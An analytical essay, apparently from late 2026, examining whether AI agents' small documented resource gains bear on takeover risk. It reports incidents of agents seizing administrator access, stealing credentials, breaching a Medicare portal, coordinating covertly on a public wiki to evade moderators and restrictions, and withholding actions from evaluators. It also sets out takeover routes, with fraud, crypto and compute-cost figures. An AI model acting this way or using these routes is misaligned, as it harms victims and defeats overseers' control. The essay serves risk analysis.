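According to OpenAI's report, agents had administrator control of the package server for about eight days, until their heavy use crashed it. On 19 July, agents became administrators of a research cluster and read hundreds of stored passwords and keys. They also opened new routes into OpenAI's cloud that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. In response, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and began rebuilding the cluster, a database and the storage behind them.

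The order of events is less accurate. The first takeover of the package server came before the attack on Hugging Face. Some of the agents active on 19 July belonged to a separate test run and used a different internal model. They had found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind.

The amount can't be checked because OpenAI doesn't say what share of its computers the cluster makes up. OpenAI places the damage in its research systems and reports no effect on customer data or products, which makes "a large part of OpenAI" look too strong. But OpenAI has an interest in making the damage look contained, and METR's outside investigators can't correct its account because their investigation didn't cover OpenAI's own infrastructure or the extent of the compromise. Russell may know something unpublished, but the public evidence shows only that agents gained administrator control of some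 of OpenAI's research infrastructure, so "a big chunk" is a guess.

"Lost control" here means that agents could do things on those machines that nobody had authorised. OpenAI's staff could still stop the test runs, and they began doing so within three hours of the theft of the secrets on 19 July.

### Taking for a task and accumulating

An agent accumulates resources when it collects more than any current task needs and keeps them for later, rather than taking what a task seems to need and stopping when the task ends. If takeover requires a long build-up of resources, accumulation is the behaviour to worry about.

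In the wallet case, the model clearly took tokens to complete a task. It looked through hundreds of addresses, spent from one and kept nothing. This is weaker evidence against hoarding than it seems, because the tokens were worthless and even a model set on hoarding would have had no reason to collect them.

The Hugging Face attack is more informative because the agents held credentials for several cloud environments and could have tried to run their own programs there for profit. OpenAI describes no ransom demand, no sale of data and no attempt to copy the agents' own model to outside machines. The agents were after a better test score, which supports the reassuring reading. OpenAI's preliminary experiments support it too. When the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get, its tendency to break into out-of-scope systems fell to less than one per cent of its earlier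 level.

ROME fits this pattern less well, because its mining served no task that anyone had set. Of the three cases, it is the only one that looks like earning money for its own sake, but it also has the least published detail. Nobody has shown that ROME kept or spent any cryptocurrency.

An agent that takes resources for a task also has no natural stopping point if the task is impossible. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to work. Some agents do stop on their own. Hindustan Times mentions an Anthropic research model that broke into unrelated accounts during a test and then backed off. But the documented amounts may be small partly because people assigned small tasks.

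The message board makes the distinction harder to apply. Many agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group, so "serving an assigned task" describes them only loosely. The keys that one set of agents stole on 13 July gave another set administrator access six days later. Resources can build up without any agent planning it, as long as agents leave what they take where others can find it.

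### Small in money, larger in access

The three takings brought in almost no measurable money. The mining may not have produced any coins, the fees were in worthless tokens, and no income was reported from Hugging Face. The 20 dollars that Pip earned from its first customer is more than these agents have been shown to have made.

The Hugging Face case is large when measured by access. Agents reached Hugging Face's working systems and became administrators inside a leading AI developer. They paid for none of this access, so their lack of income is weak evidence of what they could have obtained.

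Some resources seem to require a more capable model to take than others. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, which requires a strong model. ROME is much weaker, and by its developers' figures it solved only about a quarter of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. But it could already reach the processors it used, so it had far fewer defences to get past.

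If premise 1 is only about money, it is true of these takings but shows little, because two of the three did not involve trying to get rich and the motive in the third is unknown. The premise is stronger if it is about holdings that last. The longest that agents are known to have held any of the valuable systems is about eight days, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack depended throughout on computers that OpenAI could switch off. The argument then depends mostly on premise 2, that the gains are fragile, and on people noticing in time to end them.

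In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the METR report's investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot" and adds that it might be the last one. People on either side of the argument could accept that description, because a warning shot does limited damage. The suggestion that it might be the last is a prediction about what more capable agents will do, and the size of this attack is not enough to establish it.

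## How much a takeover would need, and why the answer depends on the route

According to premise 3 of the argument from small gains, takeover needs far more resources than anyone has seen an AI system obtain. But the amount needed depends on how the AI would attempt it, and for some routes dollars are the wrong unit.

Most takeover scenarios involve one or more of four routes. An AI system could use money it had earned or stolen to buy computing power and run many copies of itself. It could use computers that its developer already owns. It could gain control of an industrial base (mines, power plants, factories) that runs without people. Or it could work through people it had recruited or deceived. A real attempt might combine several routes, but the resources they require differ so much that it helps to look at them separately.

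### Paying its own way

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) defines autonomous replication and adaptation as an AI system's ability to make money, turn money or other resources into computing power, install itself on new machines, and try something else when a strategy fails. The worry is that if thousands or millions of copies ran for years outside human control, it would be very hard to say what they could not do.

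*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024) reduces the question to whether an AI can earn enough per hour to pay for its processor. If a processor costs a dollar an hour and the AI can reliably earn that much, it can keep itself running. If it can earn more, it can pay for copies that also earn, and the population grows exponentially until something limits it.

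Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, spell out the costs. An agent funds itself if, over some period,

expected revenue ≥ running the model + outside tools + servers and storage + transaction fees + failed attempts.

To survive, an AI agent must also start new copies faster than people shut the old ones down. If a new copy costs 2,000 dollars to set up and the average copy lasts ten weeks, each copy has to earn 200 dollars a week on top of its running costs just to pay for its replacement. An agent that only covers its running costs will therefore die out.

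There is little evidence that agents can earn this much, as Qu and colleagues admit. They cite an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and made about 200 dollars in a week, or 1.19 dollars an hour. They also mention a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run, so an agent like this might just cover its costs. In 2025, leading agents succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time on a benchmark of whole freelance projects, though newer agents may do much better.

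### What stolen money would buy

Fraud such as business email compromise pays better than blogging. In this scheme, criminals take over or imitate a company's email account to get somebody to transfer money. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) puts reported losses from it at 3 billion dollars in 2025. If AI agents captured 5 per cent of that, a share chosen only for illustration, they would take about 150 million dollars a year.

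IC3's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) gives a larger figure, calling this fraud "the $55 billion scam". That is a worldwide total for the ten years and three months to December 2023, not an annual one. The yearly average is about $5.4 billion, and 5 per cent of that is $270 million. The total also counts "exposed" losses, which include money that criminals tried to steal but did not get.

Both figures could overstate or understate criminals' income. CyberScoop points out that an unknown number of victims never report the crime. But criminals don't keep everything they take. When victims report a fraudulent transfer quickly, IC3 can alert the banks, which can sometimes freeze the money.

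The cloud company Nebius charges 4.50 dollars an hour for one H100, a widely used Nvidia processor, from 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At that price, a server with eight H100s costs 36 dollars an hour, or about 315,000 dollars a year. The 20 dollars that Yun, the iLands agent, could not earn would have rented such a server for 33 minutes.

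| Money per year | Servers it rents | Processors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million dollars | 3 | 25 |
| 150 million dollars | 475 | 3,800 |
| 270 million dollars | 855 | 6,850 |

Some rental prices are lower. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) gives a price of 5 to 8 dollars an hour for two H100s. At 5 dollars, 150 million dollars would rent about 855 servers instead of 475. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, reports a median of 5.45 dollars an hour for the newest processors and 1.60 for a group that includes the H100 and older, weaker processors.

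But prices have been rising, so a fixed sum of money has bought less computing time. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that H100 rents rose by 35 per cent during 2026, while *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 54 per cent. These percentages are rough, since they differ even though both come from the same data company. Both articles report that the rent of the newer H200 more than doubled.

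The number of copies that 475 servers with eight H100s each could run depends heavily on the model. A mid-sized open model, Qwen3.5-122B, fits on two H100s, so the servers could hold 1,900 copies of it. A much larger model might take up 5 terabytes. Each server has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so one copy would need at least eight servers, and all 475 could hold only 59 copies. The number of agents at work would be higher in both cases, because one copy can work on many tasks at once. Still, the sceptics have a point that hosting is expensive, since the models most able to take over are probably also the ones that need the most hardware per copy, and a criminal budget could run the fewest copies of them.

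AI developers have far larger budgets. Elon Musk said that SpaceX, which also develops AI models, had secured 40 billion dollars in debt to buy processors and expand its data centres, according to Asianet Newsable. Assuming each processor costs 50,000 dollars, including its share of the building, that loan would pay for 800,000 processors, compared with the 3,800 that the fraud budget could rent. Rogue agents running on 3,800 processors could do a great deal of damage, but to take over they would have to beat opponents with hundreds of times more computing power and, in many cases, better models.

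### Would anyone sell to it?

People disagree about whether an AI system could spend 150 million dollars on servers at all. Sceptics doubt it because sellers check who their customers are. Qu and colleagues treat this as the weak point of an agent that has money but cannot yet copy itself. They argue that such an agent depends on one host or one account tied to somebody's identity, so closing that account stops it no matter how much money it has.

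Cryptocurrency removes part of this obstacle. A bank must verify its customers' identities and can freeze their accounts, but anyone with the key to a crypto wallet can spend from it without giving a name. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, explain that controls remain mainly where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, goods or services. They also list ways around those controls, such as exchanges that barely enforce identity checks. Some companies that sell access to AI models and cloud servers already accept cryptocurrency directly. If a seller requires a name, an agent could pay a person to open the account.

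If nobody can freeze an agent's money, nobody can recover it after the agent makes a mistake. Marino and Juels describe an agent called Lobstar Wilde that meant to tip somebody about 100 dollars in cryptocurrency and sent tokens worth 450,000 dollars. Another, AIxbt, sent 100,000 dollars' worth to an attacker who had covertly given it a command. These agents held far more than Yun or Pip did, and lost much of it without any bank or government intervening.

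A large order from a single provider would also attract attention. A customer who spent 150 million dollars a year at Nebius would account for about 6.5 per cent of the company's AI cloud revenue at its latest quarterly rate, and Nebius would want to meet them. But Sarı tracks 75 providers, and spreading the order evenly across them would mean renting about six servers from each, as a small start-up might. To keep the agents out, identity checks would have to work at nearly all of these companies, and they don't work very well if the agents can hire a human to pass them.

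Even a seller who doesn't vet customers may have no servers to rent. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* reports that in early September a customer offered up to 100,000 yuan (roughly 14,000 dollars) a month per server for a three-month rental and found no supply. That customer was a legitimate firm, and a rogue agent would face the same shortage.

Some agents could avoid the large expense of hosting a model by renting one. *Personality Self-Replicators* considers agents built on OpenClaw, a program that connects a rented model to tools and a set of files describing the agent's character and aims. To copy itself, such an agent only has to upload about 50 kilobytes of text and start the program somewhere else. This makes copying almost free, but the new copy still has to pay for every request to the model, and the company that runs the model can refuse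 to serve it.

Computing power gets harder to buy as the amount grows. An agent could probably rent a few servers today if it had the money. Getting hundreds would take a criminal business and a lot of human help, and hundreds of thousands seem out of reach for any buyer that has to stay hidden.

### Using the developer's own computers

An AI system that already runs inside an AI company doesn't have to buy anything. The company has paid for the processors and installed the model on them, and its staff have often given agents the accounts and permissions to do their work. The system would need to use those machines for its own purposes without anyone noticing, or at least without anyone stopping it in time.

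For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed whether the most capable internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR's staff access to the models, including their unedited reasoning, and private information about how the models were monitored. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected that robustness to increase substantially within months.

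The Hugging Face incident in July fits this description fairly well, since the agents became administrators of an OpenAI research cluster and staff began shutting them down within hours. METR's conclusion also deserves some caution. The companies could withdraw silently or redact information, and METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its core assessment, though it stands by what it published.

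The cost example shows why wallet balances are a poor measure of the computing power agents could obtain. The proceeds of a year of fraud would rent 3,800 processors, which is less than half a per cent of the total in a company with 800,000. Agents that diverted that share would obtain computing power worth 150 million dollars a year without receiving money, dealing with a seller or showing identification.

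Agents inside an AI developer would find it harder to keep extra processors than to take them. Processors are scarce, so another team is usually waiting to use any that go missing, and the company can also cut the power. To take over, the agents would need to survive a determined attempt to shut them down, or finish before anyone tried. They might also gain influence without holding any extra processors. Agents that help write the code or choose the training data for the next model could change how that model behaves, which would not show up in any total of resources gained.

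People who doubt this route can point to METR's judgement that agents in early 2026 lacked the means to make a rogue deployment highly robust. That is a much better reason for reassurance than Yun's failure to sell an article, but it is temporary, given what METR expected to happen next.

### An industrial base that runs without people

At the other extreme, an AI system would no longer need humans at all. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, calls this self-sufficient AI. If every human died, the AI systems could still run the power plants, repair what broke, mine the quartz and make the chips to keep expanding their population. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee, the journalist who asked where a rogue AI's army would come from, debate when this might happen.

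Cotra thinks it is more likely than not to happen within 10 years. Lee puts the chance that it happens within 20 years below 10 per cent. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Lee's main evidence is that machines in the physical world spread slowly even when they work. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that travel at four miles an hour, were bringing people lunch. He wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere, and he cannot identify any missing technology that would explain it. Humanoid robots are far harder to build. The human hand has many touch sensors, and a human body can work for decades, whereas a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days.

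Cotra replies that the robots' hardware may be less of a problem than the AI that controls it. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, which might quickly become useful with better AI. She asks whether we should extrapolate if production doubled every year. Starting from 10,000 in the first year, ten years of doubling would produce about 10 million robots in total, and reaching 100 million would take a little over 13 years. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion robots, so the two don't differ much on manufacturing speed. They disagree mostly about whether a good enough prototype exists yet, and so whether those 10 to 20 years have begun.

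The result depends heavily on how long the robots last. In the tenth year of that doubling, factories would make about 5 million robots. If each lasted a year, about 5 million would be working at any time. If each lasted a week, fewer than 100,000 would be, and the AI systems would need an enormous repair industry to keep that number from falling. This supports Lee's emphasis on repair costs, though a week is an extreme case and robots could become sturdier.

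They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more intelligent systems could work out the rest by reading, experimenting and doing it badly at first. Lee isn't sure automation would be that profitable, since a factory without staff might not produce chips any faster.

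Cotra sees another path that wouldn't need most of the robots. Highly intelligent AI systems might direct people in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that enough smart AI would probably find a way, but thinks it could take decades. This path is the weakest part of the case for a short timeline, because nobody can yet point to a trend that leads to such machines.

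Lee's scepticism seems right for the next few years, and Cotra herself calls self-sufficiency a fairly late milestone. But neither forecast relies on how much money agents have obtained. An industrial base of this kind would cost trillions of dollars, and companies would build it openly because it was profitable. An AI system would then need to gain control of something other people had paid for. The useful measures are those Cotra and Lee would watch, such as the number of robots, their price, how long they last and how much of chip-making still needs human hands.

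An AI could also take over without being self-sufficient. Cotra ties self-sufficiency to human extinction, because an AI that needs people to run its power plants would lose its electricity if it killed them. A takeover as defined here only requires control that people cannot reverse, and people could still be running the plants under that control.

### Working through people

If people still do the work, how much a takeover needs depends on how many of them an AI system would have to control. Cotra suggests a scenario in which AI systems have all the expertise and unskilled workers wear cameras and earpieces and follow instructions. Lee agrees that this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but he thinks it would take tens of millions of people, not the thousand Cotra asks about. Somebody has to be at the mine in Chile and somebody else has to climb the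 telephone pole, and these places are too far apart for a small group to cover. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people.

Whether money matters depends on how many people a takeover needs. Paying 1,000 people 50,000 dollars a year costs 50 million dollars, a third of the illustrative fraud budget. For 10 million people, even 10,000 dollars each per year comes to 100 billion, which no hidden criminal operation could raise. Cotra argues that once the number needed falls to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing defectors become very important in takeover scenarios.

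But an AI system in control of a working economy would not have to pay the miners, because their employers already do. It would need influence over the much smaller group of people who give instructions, and they might not know whom they were helping. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that an AI able to entice or coerce people into acting for it would need no robots, and that history's most powerful tyrants also relied on words to get millions of others to act. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

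Email fraud is a small example of how control can replace ownership. The criminal doesn't own the victim's bank account, but sends a message that persuades an employee with authority over it to transfer the money. A criminal with little money can do this as well as a rich one. IC3's worldwide total averages roughly $182,000 in exposed losses per incident, across about 305,000 incidents.

Cryptocurrency might also help an AI system hire people who have no reason to trust it. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and release it automatically when set conditions are met. Marino and Juels argue that such contracts make payment for finished work close to guaranteed, so two parties can deal with each other without knowing each other's identity. They are describing what the technology allows, not a documented workforce.

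Deceiving an employee once is very different from controlling an institution for good. Most email frauds come to light when the money fails to arrive where it should. An official who follows an AI's advice can stop, and subordinates can refuse, leak or resign. Lee hopes and expects that people would not put up with being directed through earpieces. Deception prevents such resistance only while it lasts, and in a takeover it would have to last until the AI no longer needed it. Ord's tyrants are an imperfect precedent for the same reason. They gained power through other people, but they all eventually lost it or died.

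On balance, this argument makes Lee's demand for an army less decisive, since armies already exist and take orders from people. It doesn't show that an AI system could keep control of one. The relevant evidence would be how many officials rely on AI advice, how often they check it, and whether agents can get people to make sacrifices or break the law. Truth Terminal's followers on X are closer to this than its wallet is, but they are only weak evidence, because following a funny account takes very little effort.

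### Where small sums are informative

Small sums are most informative about an AI system that has to fund itself. Such a system would have to grow from a few servers to hundreds and then to many thousands, and each stage costs more than the one before. If agents cannot earn 36 dollars an hour, they are not close to renting a fleet of servers. Even for this route the evidence is incomplete, because most of the agents studied were trying to earn money honestly, and the large sums are in fraud.

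The same sums are nearly irrelevant for an AI system inside a developer, which could obtain computing power worth 150 million dollars a year without having any money of its own. The main obstacles are monitoring and the developer's ability to shut it down. The sums are also nearly irrelevant to the industrial route, which is so expensive that having 50 million dollars rather than 5 would make little difference. The shortage of useful robots is far better evidence that this route is some way off.

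The amount needed to take over by working through people falls in between. The AI would need money if it had to pay a workforce, but very little if it could mislead the people who already command one.

Premise 3 is therefore true of some routes and false, or at least badly framed, for others. Evidence that agents earn very little is a reason to worry less about agents that would have to rent the resources they need to take power, but it should hardly change how much we worry about agents that a company has already given processors, passwords and a part in building the next model.

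## Which cases become public, and how late

The public learns of an AI system's gains only if somebody notices them, recognises that an AI system was behind them, and publishes what happened. The selection reply is that the published cases are an unrepresentative sample. If each of these three steps happened half the time, seven cases in eight would stay unknown. But the argument from small gains is about the size of the gains, not the number of cases, and whether the missing cases are likely to be larger depends on how cases come to light.

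### Publicity and users' posts

Some systems advertise themselves, as Truth Terminal and the iLands agents did. Almost all of these cases involve gifts, because a system that asks strangers for money has to tell them it exists, while an agent that takes things has no reason to announce it.

Users also post about their own agents. For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs searched X for such posts on behalf of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London. They looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour such as ignoring instructions or gaining extra permissions.

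Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected 3.39 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each post mentioned AI together with a word for scheming or a shocked reaction, and contained an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model discarded about 95 per cent of them, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the rest from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence, with instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt. It gave 895 posts a score of at least 5. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

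On a test set of 52 posts, the model's scores matched the consensus of two human reviewers slightly better than the reviewers' scores matched each other. But 516 of the 698 incidents scored 5, which allows for partial evidence or some doubt about credibility. One incident scored 8, and none scored 9.

The resource gains in these cases were tiny. One agent gave a demo account a paid subscription by writing directly to the app's database. Another lost access to the chat service Discord and took over a different agent's account to keep posting.

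Shaffer Shane and colleagues explain why such posts are a biased sample. X has many programmers and AI enthusiasts, so coding agents are over-represented. Confidentiality stops many professionals from sharing transcripts, and people are more likely to post about something dramatic. They write that the true rate of such behaviour is almost certainly higher, though nobody can say by how much without the developers' internal data. Reported incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, but this could reflect more misbehaviour, more agents in use or more people reporting it.

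Resource gains pose a further problem because users can only post about agents they are using. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test inside OpenAI and had no user, so even a perfect search of X would have missed them until somebody else found them.

### What victims notice

Hugging Face noticed the attack on its servers while it was happening. It cut the agents off on 13 July 2026 and told the public on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed its agents' part on 21 July. Martin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*, reports that OpenAI knew nothing of the attack until Hugging Face told it "weeks later". "Weeks" must be too long, since OpenAI made its disclosure eight days after the attack ended.

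The victim of a quieter break-in in June found no sign of it. An internal OpenAI model researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The portal blocked some of its requests, so the model found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model saw patient records or kept a way back in. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

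Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, learned of the break-in from an email. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delay from documents that the government released in November. The break-in happened between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in San Francisco). OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about the break-in nine days after the email.

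SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was in New York when he announced the breach on 23 September. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes him as saying OpenAI took "way too long" to tell the government.

Victims tend to notice an intrusion when it causes damage, raises their costs or sets off an alarm. An agent that reads some files and leaves may do none of these, especially on an old system that few people watch. The cases victims report should therefore be larger and more disruptive than average, and come from owners with good security staff.

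### How outsiders found the German wiki

DseWiki is a German website for programmers that anyone can edit. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the site had received about 20 edits in the decade before OpenAI's agents started writing to it on 24 May 2026. The agents were working on timed web research tasks and used the site to pass each other answers and links. They also shared ways around OpenAI's restrictions and kept pages that helped them work out when their sessions were about to end.

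A moderator noticed the agents' pages on 2 June and cleaned them up as spam. Willison (2026) gives the later dates in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. On 19 June they worked out that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so they made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. Visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco appeared on 21 June, browsing the way people do. The edits stopped the next day, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

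By late June a moderator had seen the activity, and somebody at OpenAI had probably recognised it. The public heard nothing until 4 September, when four outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report.

The researchers found the hijacked website partly through a good guess. After the Hugging Face attack, they asked an AI model, Kimi K3, what kinds of software an agent could write to using only the type of web request that normally fetches a page, and its list included old wikis. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, 2026) describes how the researchers then identified who had made the edits. The edits came at superhuman speed and dealt with the kind of technical question used in AI tests. About half the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Much of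 the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses.

Reported totals range from 15,000 to 18,000, mainly because they count different things. SiliconANGLE gives roughly 17,000 posts on DseWiki and roughly 18,000 across all the sites in the report. Seetharaman and Satter give "more than 15,000 edits" on DseWiki, which is consistent with 17,000. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) puts all 18,000 on DseWiki, probably by using the total for all the sites as the count for the main one.

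Accounts of how long it lasted differ for a similar reason. Ars Technica reports six weeks, which fits the period from the first DseWiki posts to the last burst in July. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports roughly two months, which fits a start on 11 May, when agents made test edits on another wiki.

After the report was published, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an AI researcher in Germany, gave its data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere, according to Axios. His group of volunteers says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of the finds are a handful of posts, and outsiders have not confirmed many of them. This kind of search works best on agents that write in public and resemble agents people already know about. It would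 miss an agent that quietly rented a server under an ordinary name.

AI incident databases do little to fill such gaps, because many of them draw heavily on news stories. The wiki case appears at least three times in the OECD's incident monitor, in entries with AI-generated summaries. Two of them give the wrong year: *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start of the case to May 2023, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines the case with the attack on Hugging Face. The duplicates and wrong dates would distort any trend estimated by counting these entries.

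### What developers find and choose to publish

Developers have the best evidence, since their logs can contain an agent's commands and often its reasoning. OpenAI found both the Medicare case and the test wallet case in its logs. But a developer has to look through the logs and then decide to publish what it finds.

On 5 September OpenAI explained why it had not published the wiki case. In a statement printed in full in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had historically treated misalignment as a research question and reported it in research publications. It considered the wiki case similar to behaviour it had already described. The Hugging Face attack had affected the security of both companies, so OpenAI treated it as a security incident and disclosed it within a day.

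Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. Four people said that some investigators wanted to widen the investigation but met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged an investigation.

Both accounts could be true. Classifying an incident as research removes the pressure to publish it quickly, and a company already in trouble has little reason to hurry. OpenAI's explanation is plausible for June, when nobody had heard of the Hugging Face attack. It is weaker for the six weeks after 21 July, when the company knew that its agents' behaviour could do real damage.

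No law in the United States required disclosure. Nolan notes that the European Union's AI Act gives developers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report serious incidents, and two days for the most severe. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report on the wiki, but would not say when. Reports to the Commission don't automatically become public.

On 16 September, OpenAI published new reporting rules in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six cases. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's admission that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". Any employee can now flag a case. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, OpenAI will publish ready cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within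 twelve. More complex cases can take longer, particularly if they involve third parties. Cases in which an AI takes resources from an outsider always involve a third party, so the deadlines are loosest for the cases that matter most to the argument from small gains.

According to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI acknowledged that the first six cases were not a complete list. By mid-October the company's page listed 19. Știrile ProTV's *53 de imagini ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT, divulgate de agenții OpenAI*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's, cites a person briefed on the matter who put the internal count at about two dozen in mid-September. The number kept growing as staff read more logs, which OpenAI expects to take months. The published and internal counts may use different definitions of an incident, so the difference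 between them is not a reliable measure of what OpenAI has yet to publish.

Differences between companies also distort the sample. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of the 24 cases METR took from public documents, 21 came from documents Anthropic published with its models and three came from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may simply publish more, so these counts don't show that its agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. METR adds that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

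Outside investigators could correct for this if they had enough access. The three who studied the Hugging Face attack for METR spent a total of six days at OpenAI. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups get access only at OpenAI's discretion and want to stay on good terms with the company.

### From event to disclosure

The table compares five cases from 2026 in which AI systems took resources. One, from OpenAI's September batch, involved a model that found an exposed API key (a password that programs use) while looking up earnings figures and used it without permission. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the date OpenAI discovered the incident.

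| Case | When it happened | Who noticed, and when | First public report | Days from start to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key | By 25 May | OpenAI, 25 May | OpenAI, 16 September | At least 114 |
| DseWiki | From 24 May | A moderator, 2 June; probably OpenAI, 21 June | Outside researchers, 4 September | 103 |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, by 12 August; the agency saw OpenAI's email on 11 September | Albanese, 23 September | 97 |
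| Test wallet | 26 June | OpenAI, 25 September | OpenAI, by 16 October | Up to 112 |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July | 5 |

Four of the five cases took more than three months to become public. The fifth, which came out sooner, had a victim who was paying attention. The earlier calculation of how soon a takeover could come used an illustrative delay of three months between a gain and its publication. That is therefore about right for gains that nobody outside the developer notices. But the table includes only cases that have become public. Some cases from May and June may still be unpublished, so the true average delay is probably longer.

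The delays also have different causes. OpenAI knew about the API key case for 16 weeks before publishing it. By Grigera Naón's dates, the wallet case took 13 weeks to discover and at most three to publish. New reporting rules can shorten the time it takes to publish a case, but not the time it takes to find one.

Companies may also be finding cases faster. OpenAI says it now monitors all of its training and evaluation traffic for misalignment. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) mentions a case from 6 October that was on the company's page by 16 October. If this continues, a lack of new cases will be better evidence that AIs are not taking resources than it was in the spring.

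### Are the missing cases likely to be larger?

The selection reply fits the record from 2024. The most famous case then was Truth Terminal, so the record showed mainly which systems had attracted an audience. The 2026 cases, by contrast, involved some of the most capable models in existence, none of which was seeking a human audience. These cases became public through a victim's alarm, audits of logs and outsiders' searches. They still brought in almost no money, so nobody can now dismiss the record as a collection of publicity stunts.

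The documented cases are also not a random sample. The wiki agents wrote on public pages under names that pointed to OpenAI. Most of the cases come from one company that reviewed its logs after a scandal, and those logs don't cover agents that other people run on their own machines.

People who think the record is roughly complete can reply that large thefts attract more attention than small ones. Somebody who loses a million dollars will complain, but nobody complained about the test tokens. OpenAI's distinction between security and research should have a similar effect, because it made harmful cases more likely to become public than harmless ones. The typical documented gain would then be larger than the typical hidden one.

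This reply is strong for money and fairly strong for processors, whose owners pay for them and can see when they are busy. It is much weaker for data and access, because owners still have their files after someone copies them. In one of the June cases that OpenAI rates as critical, a model that was meant to look up public information got into an organisation's internal system and made changes to it. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* reports that the model kept its access after the changes were undone, downloaded 147,451 rows from non-public tables, and didn't tell the evaluators. In the other critical case, a model got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. OpenAI didn't publish either case until October, despite the amount of data taken.

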